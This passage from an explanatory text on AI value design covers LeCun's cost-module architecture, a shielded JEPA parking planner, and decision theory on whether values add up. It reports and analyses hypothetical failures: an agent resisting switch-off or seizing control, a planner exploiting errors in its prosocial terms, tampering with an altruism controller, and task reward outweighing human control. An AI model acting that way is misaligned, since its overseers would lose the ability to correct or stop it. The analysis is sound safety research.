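3. A world model predicts the states that would follow.
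4. The cost module scores those states.
5. The actor revises the sequence to lower the cost, then acts.

The cost has a task term, which measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail terms, which apply to every predicted state and are fixed once the system is built. The planner in the example above likewise applied its goal term at the end and its obstacle term along the whole route. For long tasks, such as travelling from New York to Paris, a high-level plan sets goals for more detailed plans, and guardrails apply at every level. LeCun presents this as safety by design instead of by fine-tuning, and notes that the procedure is the same as model predictive control, a standard engineering method.

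LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* gives more detail about the drives. The cost of a state s is

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The first sum contains the intrinsic costs, which are built-in drives such as avoiding pain or seeking new information. The second is the critic, a set of learned terms that predict future intrinsic costs, because the agent can't simulate the distant future in detail. A module called the configurator can change the weights u and v to suit the task, so testing the drives at one setting would not cover every sum the agent might use.

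### A test with parked trucks

In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) built a working version of part of this design. They used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the kind of world model LeCun recommends, which predicts an abstract representation of the future instead of every pixel. Their planner used camera images to park simulated vehicles while avoiding collisions, staying inside the work area and, for a tractor with a trailer, not jackknifing.

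The safety terms in this system are strict conditions instead of added costs. The planner's target distribution is

p(plan) ∝ exp(−cost/λ) × (1 if the plan meets every constraint, otherwise 0)

This is a product of experts in which the second expert has an energy of zero or infinity. Kim and colleagues chose it because finite penalties don't guarantee that a plan meets the constraints. Their planner averages many candidate plans, and an average of safe plans can be unsafe, as with the cyclist steered into the tree. A program called a shield therefore checks both the candidates and the final plan, and cuts each one short where continuing would leave no safe way to stop.

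The world model's predictions are not exact, so Kim and colleagues measured its errors on held-out drives and widened the predicted path to allow for them. The full system succeeded in 84.4% of car-parking trials, 82.3% of tractor-trailer trials and 99.0% of trials in a photorealistic setting. It violated no constraints in 288 trials, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. Without the shield, the tractor-trailer parked successfully in 60.4% of trials and violated a constraint in 34.4%.

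These guardrails concern positions and angles, which a simulator can label exactly. Predictions about the actions of language-model agents may be harder to use. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that relying more on a world model's predictions in such an agent's safety checks did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, and the strictest use of predictions sometimes reduced task completion.

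### Byrnes's objection

LeCun also wants agents to have prosocial drives, so that they care about people. In 2023 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that nobody knows how to write cost terms that would produce this, and that LeCun's 2022 paper covers the problem in a few phrases, such as one about noticing joy in nearby humans.

Byrnes first objected to some of the other drives. An agent that wants to avoid running out of power has a reason to resist being switched off, and a curious agent has a reason to gain control of its surroundings. Removing hunger, pain and curiosity from the sum would not be enough, because almost any goal, including designing a better solar cell, gives an agent similar reasons. The prosocial terms would have to outweigh these tendencies, and Byrnes saw no strong reason to expect that they would. Most people have both selfish and prosocial drives, and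 either kind can outweigh the other.

Byrnes then considered how someone might build a prosocial term. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate how happy and well treated the humans in it seem. Designers could train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and place it in the cost module. This network would have to give sensible scores in situations unlike any in its training data. The critic, which learns to predict those scores, would also have to predict them correctly for unfamiliar plans.

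A capable planner makes both problems harder because it searches for plans with unusually low costs, including plans whose costs are low only by mistake. Suppose a cost function is correct for all but one of a million plans, and wrongly gives that one the lowest cost. A planner that compares 100 random plans will find it once in 10,000 decisions, whereas a planner that searches all of them will choose it every time. Better planning gets the robot out of the trap at (3.16, 0), but it also makes the robot more likely to act on errors in the terms.

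In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent keeps people on a constant supply of heroin, and they thank it for continuing. In another, it makes films of happy people and alters the textures to maximize its own prosocial score. Byrnes offered these as illustrations of a large class of failures, not as predictions. Designers could make the agent avoid unfamiliar plans, but the obvious ways of doing this would also stop it from inventing anything. Byrnes said designers should solve the problem before building such an agent, but did not say it was unsolvable.

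### Replies and a modified design

One reply pointed out that the cost module would read the world model's internal representation instead of raw video. Byrnes answered that this could make labelling harder, because people would have to rate states they can't easily interpret. The representation would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed fixed. A defender of the design suggested making the world model learn very slowly, or only between released versions, so that people and the other modules could keep up.

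Others proposed better targets for the prosocial term. Before acting, the agent could predict how people would judge an outcome if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. Byrnes agreed that the original phrases were easy to improve, but did not think any known version gave strong reason for confidence.

The most developed reply argued that the design could be aligned if modified. The modified design adds an altruism controller, which records how much of the total cost normally comes from prosocial terms and how much from practical ones such as saving power. The expected balance depends on the situation. Practical terms should dominate when the robot plans how to open a cupboard, and prosocial terms when it plans a day among people. If a plan departs from the expected balance, the agent reconsiders it at a higher level. Further critic modules would check plans against human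 standards of ethics, science and reasoning. The reply also suggested that some tension between drives might be useful, since a perfectly obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

The controller would detect one kind of interaction, in which practical drives overwhelm prosocial ones. It would not detect an error in the prosocial terms. In the heroin example, those terms would score the result very highly, so the controller would detect no imbalance. The reply acknowledged that the controller could fail, that the agent might tamper with it, and that building the extra critics would require much new science. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's judgement counted, it was unclear what code would implement those critics.

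## Can human values be written as a sum of separate terms?

LeCun's design adds up one energy term per drive, so it assumes that what people care about divides into separate terms. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out the condition a person's preferences must meet to be written as such a sum. The condition depends only on the preferences, so if they don't meet it, even a perfect sampler would not make the sum represent them correctly.

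### When preferences fit a sum

Suppose several attributes describe each option, as rent, size and commute describe an office. An additive value function gives each attribute its own term and ranks options by the total:

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

The main condition for writing a person's values as a sum of separate terms is mutual preferential independence, which Keeney and Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook. When options differ in only some attributes, the person's preferences among them must stay the same whatever the shared levels of the other attributes.

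Any sum meets this condition, because the terms for the shared levels cancel. Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960) proves the converse. If the ranking is complete, consistent and continuous, and at least three attributes matter, then mutual preferential independence guarantees that an additive value function exists. With only two attributes, the ranking must meet one further condition.

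*Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2003) describes a choice of office in which each office's value can be written as a sum of separate terms. A consultant has narrowed the choice to three offices, one with a 20-minute commute and two with 25-minute commutes. The consultant decides that having 8 percentage points more clients nearby would make up for five extra minutes, and so replaces the first office with an equally good imaginary one that has both. All three commutes are now equal, so the consultant ignores them. This relies on independence, which means that a shared commute time doesn't affect how the offices compare in other ways. After similar swaps for services and size, one office has more clients nearby and a lower adjusted rent, so the consultant chooses it.

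Choosing a meal violates the condition, because most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish. No fixed pair of scores for red and white can be right for both dishes. Many authors reply that such failures come from badly chosen attributes. Adding an attribute for how well the wine suits the dish does restore the sum, but that attribute depends on both choices, so a team working only on wine could not write or test it.

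Independence may not be enough to guarantee that a ranking can be written as a sum when attributes have only a few levels. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine options, with three levels on each of two attributes, that satisfies independence but can't be written as a sum. Four of its comparisons together require one option's total to be both higher and lower than another's. For any finite list of options, a computer can check whether a sum exists by solving a set of linear inequalities, one for each comparison.

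They also warn against setting weights by asking which attribute is more important. In an additive model, the answer depends on the levels being compared. A large difference in rent may outweigh a small difference in size, and vice versa. Similarly, "honesty matters more than kindness" does not determine a weight for either.

### From a ranking to probabilities

Debreu's theorem guarantees only that the totals put options in the right order. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some papers justify an additive function by citing mutual preferential independence, without mentioning the further assumptions needed to measure strength of preference.

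A sampler's output depends on the size of the differences between totals, as well as their order. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base model and have totals of 2 and 3. The tilted distribution weights each answer by exp(V), where V is its total, so the second answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the first. Replacing each total V with exp(V) before tilting gives totals of 7.4 and 20.1, which keep the same order but make the second answer about 330,000 times as likely.

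One remedy is to infer the strength of a preference from how often people choose one option over another, as the reward models described earlier do. But this measures how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much the choice matters. For example, nearly everyone may prefer an answer without a typo, while only a small majority may notice that an answer is dangerous and choose the safer one.

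### Kagan's additive fallacy

Philosophers have a similar dispute about moral reasons. James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath, while Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Kagan (1988), in *The Additive Fallacy*, objected to this way of arguing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan held that it assumes each factor makes its own positive or negative contribution, and that an act's moral status is the sum of these contributions. One objection is that killing might seem far worse than letting die in another pair of cases that differ only in the same way. If a single pair could settle the question, the two pairs would prove opposite conclusions.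 Kagan also asked why the factors should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way.

If Kagan is right, a consideration can change its weight with context, or even its direction. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view inspired by Kant on which happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. These numbers fit that view:

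| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 3 | 0 |
| Vicious | −2 | −1 |

Happiness adds 3 in the first row and subtracts 1 in the second, so a designer who tested a happiness term only on virtuous people would give it the wrong sign for everyone else.

### Do better-described factors restore the sum?

Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* discusses an example from John Horty. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat more bearable. Defenders of additivity can answer that the basic reason is discomfort, rather than heat or rain, and that discomfort may well add to other basic reasons, such as lack of time. Similarly, someone who holds the Kantian view could say that what matters is whether people get what they deserve.

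Keeling accepts that this reply is not obviously ad hoc. But a designer would still need another part of the system to calculate discomfort from heat and rain together, and that calculation is not a sum.

Brown defends additivity differently, arguing that many apparent counterexamples count the same thing twice. "Virtuous" and "happy" overlap as claims, because each implies "virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts the shared part twice. Brown therefore adds only parts that do not overlap. For the table above, these are four claims, each ruling out one combination:

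- not both virtuous and happy: −3
- not both virtuous and unhappy: 0
- not both vicious and happy: 2
- not both vicious and unhappy: 1

The last three are true of a virtuous, happy person, and their values add up to 3. The other entries work out the same way. Almost any set of values for whole situations can be written as a sum this way, and Brown concludes that additivity, properly defined, hardly constrains those values.

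This answers Kagan's objection, but it is little help to someone building modules. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so this method needs 1,024 terms, each depending on all ten features. A designer who has to choose a short list of parts in advance still needs to know whether values add across those parts.

Keeling argues that redescribing the factors cannot remove a further problem. Suppose each factor counts as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and is multiplied by a weight. A person ought to act if the total is positive. Some decisions require at least one of two factors, and others require both. When only one factor is present, the total is w₁ − w₂ or w₂ − w₁, depending on which it is. These are opposite numbers, so the model can give both cases the same answer only if both totals are zero. If a total of zero is enough to justify acting, the model can represent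 "at least one" but not "both". If zero is not enough, it can represent "both" but not "at least one".

Keeling argues that no plausible modification avoids this dilemma. A software designer can get around it more easily than a moral theorist, because each decision can have its own threshold. With both weights equal to 1, the total is 2, 0 or −2, so a threshold of −1 gives "at least one" and a threshold of 1 gives "both". But no threshold works if the right decision is to run when it is both hot and rainy or neither, and to stay in otherwise.

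### Combining several people's values

A designer who wants to serve many people also has to combine their values. One approach treats this as Bayesian inference. It assumes that there is a best set of preferences U, and that each person's stated preferences Vᵢ are a noisy report of it:

p(U | V₁, …, Vₙ) ∝ p(U) × p(V₁ | U) × … × p(Vₙ | U)

The posterior over preferences U, given people's reports, is a product of experts with one energy term for each person and one for the prior p(U). The prior can make preferences that violate basic rights extremely unlikely. The formula assumes the reports are independent given U, and vote-buying or a shared rumour would break that assumption.

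A simple version of this model also treats all disagreement as error. Suppose 50 people want a room at a baseline temperature and 50 want it 4 degrees warmer. If each report has a variance of 1 and the prior is flat, the result is N(2, 1/100), which puts nearly all the probability close to 2 degrees above the baseline, a temperature nobody asked for. A richer model can allow for groups with different values, but then someone has to decide how much each group counts.

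Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asks how a group could behave as one rational agent, without assuming a single right answer. Such a group maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It must also depend continuously on its members and meet a weak unanimity condition, which applies only when all members hold the same beliefs. Dietrich proves that, except when there are exactly two possible states of the world, the group must then add its members' utilities with fixed weights and multiply their probabilities after raising each to a power, where the powers add up to one.

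In Dietrich's example, two men are deciding whether to fight a duel. There are three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man gives these probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and the second gives them 15%, 15% and 70%. Both then learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon. The pair's average utility is 0.5 if the first man wins, −2 if the second wins and 0 if they don't fight. The table shows the pair's expected utility from a duel.

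| How the group combines beliefs | Combine, then update | Update, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Multiply, with equal powers of ½ | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With ordinary averaging, whether the group prefers to fight depends on whether its members' probabilities are combined before or after they are updated on the new information. Multiplying the probabilities avoids this because the new information removes one possibility and rescales the others, which has the same effect before or after combining.

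This result supports adding the utilities of different people, but it does not imply that any one person's utility can be split into separate terms for honesty and kindness. Each person's utility can still have the wine-and-dish problem.

Multiplying probabilities also has a drawback, because the result can depend on how someone groups the outcomes. Suppose three experts give outcomes A, B and C odds of 2:1:1, 1:2:1 and 1:1:2. If each expert's probabilities are raised to the power 1/3, the product gives all three outcomes a probability of 33.3%. If the experts first merge B and C into "not A", the probability of A becomes 32.5%. An ordinary average gives 33.3% either way.

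The difference can be much larger. Suppose two drives each refuse a request half the time. The first gives a brief answer 49% of the time and a detailed one 1% of the time, and the second does the reverse. With powers of ½, the combined system refuses 78% of the time. If the designer had treated both kinds of answer as a single option, "help", it would refuse 50% of the time. Both drives help equally often, so the extra refusals come from their different preferences about length.

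### Why a penalty is not a prohibition

Most energies give a violation a finite penalty. If the penalty is 8, a forbidden output is e⁻⁸ times as likely as an otherwise equal permitted one, or about 1/3,000. But if the forbidden output scores 10 higher on task reward, its net advantage is 2, making it about 7 times as likely as the permitted one. A planner that picks the highest total would always choose it.

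The penalty therefore discourages forbidden outputs, but enough reward can outweigh it. In tests where breaking the rule brings no benefit, it would look almost like a ban. Adding a new drive can also make an adequate penalty too small. Suppose the penalty is 8 and task rewards never differ by more than 3. A forbidden output is then at most about 1/150 as likely as an equally common permitted one. If other teams add three drives, each worth up to 3 points, the difference in reward can reach 12, and the forbidden output can become about 55 times as likely as the permitted one, although nobody has changed the safety term. A larger penalty would prevent this only if someone could limit the total of all the other rewards, including those that teams add later.

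A strict constraint gives forbidden outputs infinite energy, so their probability is zero however well they score on other terms. The parking system in the previous section uses such constraints. Robert Nozick's "side constraints" in moral philosophy are similarly absolute, and forbid a person to break a rule even to prevent more violations of it. If each lie instead carried a penalty, telling one lie to prevent five would be the better choice.

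When Moskovitz and colleagues adjusted weights to hold each reward near a target, they constrained the average reward rather than the reward of each output. Suppose forbidden and permitted outputs are equally common in the base model, and the forbidden ones receive 10 more units of reward. Limiting them to 1% of outputs requires a penalty of 14.6, and if the extra reward rises to 12, the penalty has to rise to 16.6. The designer fixes the rate of violations and lets the penalty vary. However, 1% of outputs still break the rule, and the program has to find a new penalty whenever another reward changes.

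### Constraints, priorities and thresholds

Different rules can lead to different choices from the same scores. Suppose answer A has a harm score of 0 and a helpfulness score of 1, answer B scores 1 and 6, and answer C scores 4 and 25. The last column of the table shows what happens if A is unavailable.

| Rule | A, B and C available | Only B and C available |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness minus 4 × harm | C | C |
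| No harm allowed, then most helpful | A | no answer |
| Least harm, then most helpful | A | B |
| Harm of at most 1, then most helpful | B | B |

The sum allows the most harmful answer because its helpfulness outweighs the harm. A strict constraint prevents that, but it can rule out every answer, especially when several constraints apply at once. Strict constraints are also hard to apply under uncertainty. If almost every action carries a small risk of harm, a rule against any risk forbids almost everything, so the designer has to decide how much risk to accept.

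The third rule is a priority order, also called a lexicographic preference. It always gives an answer if any option exists, and lower values matter only when options tie on the higher ones. On a finely graded scale, ties almost never happen, so a tiny reduction in harm outweighs any amount of helpfulness. If the attributes vary continuously, no function that gives each option a single number, including an energy function, can represent such an order.

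When scores are coarse, a weighted sum can reproduce a priority order if the weights are far enough apart. For three values scored in whole numbers from 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 rank every option correctly. Inserting a new value in second place means raising the top weight to 1,000, so the weights depend on the full list of values.

A threshold, as in the last row of the table, stops small differences in harm from deciding everything. In the humanoid robot example from the previous section, the threshold for a policy was a 90% chance of staying upright. But a threshold treats a score just below the limit very differently from one just above it, and it gives no reason to reduce harm further once an answer passes.

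Judgement in context is the most flexible method, because the weight of one consideration can depend on all the others. It can handle Kagan's cases, and under it the same blunt remark can count as helpful in a code review and cruel in a letter of condolence. But nobody can test it one value at a time, since the values don't have fixed effects.

### How published specifications relate values

OpenAI's Model Spec mixes several of these methods. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a formal framework for how OpenAI's models should behave. An earlier version set out a chain of command that, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, put platform rules first, then developers' instructions, then users' requests. This order ranks sources of instructions, so it does not settle a conflict between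 two values within one request.

Other parts of that version relate values in different ways. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, one section balances users' autonomy against precautions against helping with harm or abuse, and aims to cover every reason for refusing a request. Another sets a warm, empathetic and helpful default conversational style and explains how to adapt it. As Maginative notes, the model may discuss controversial topics, but restrictions against concrete harm remain. Such restrictions can act as constraints, while other considerations can override a default. Balancing autonomy against precaution takes judgement, because the instruction does not specify how much risk would justify a refusal.

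Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Microsoft's AI division wants to build systems that are subordinate, controllable and designed to serve human interests. A weighted sum fits that aim poorly, because a valuable enough task could outweigh the term for human control and justify resisting it. A designer who wants control to hold regardless of the task's value needs a strict constraint or a priority order.

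However, a written specification does not determine what a model learns. If developers train a model with one finite reward for following the written rules and another for completing tasks, the training objective again allows a large enough task reward to outweigh the reward lost by breaking the rules.
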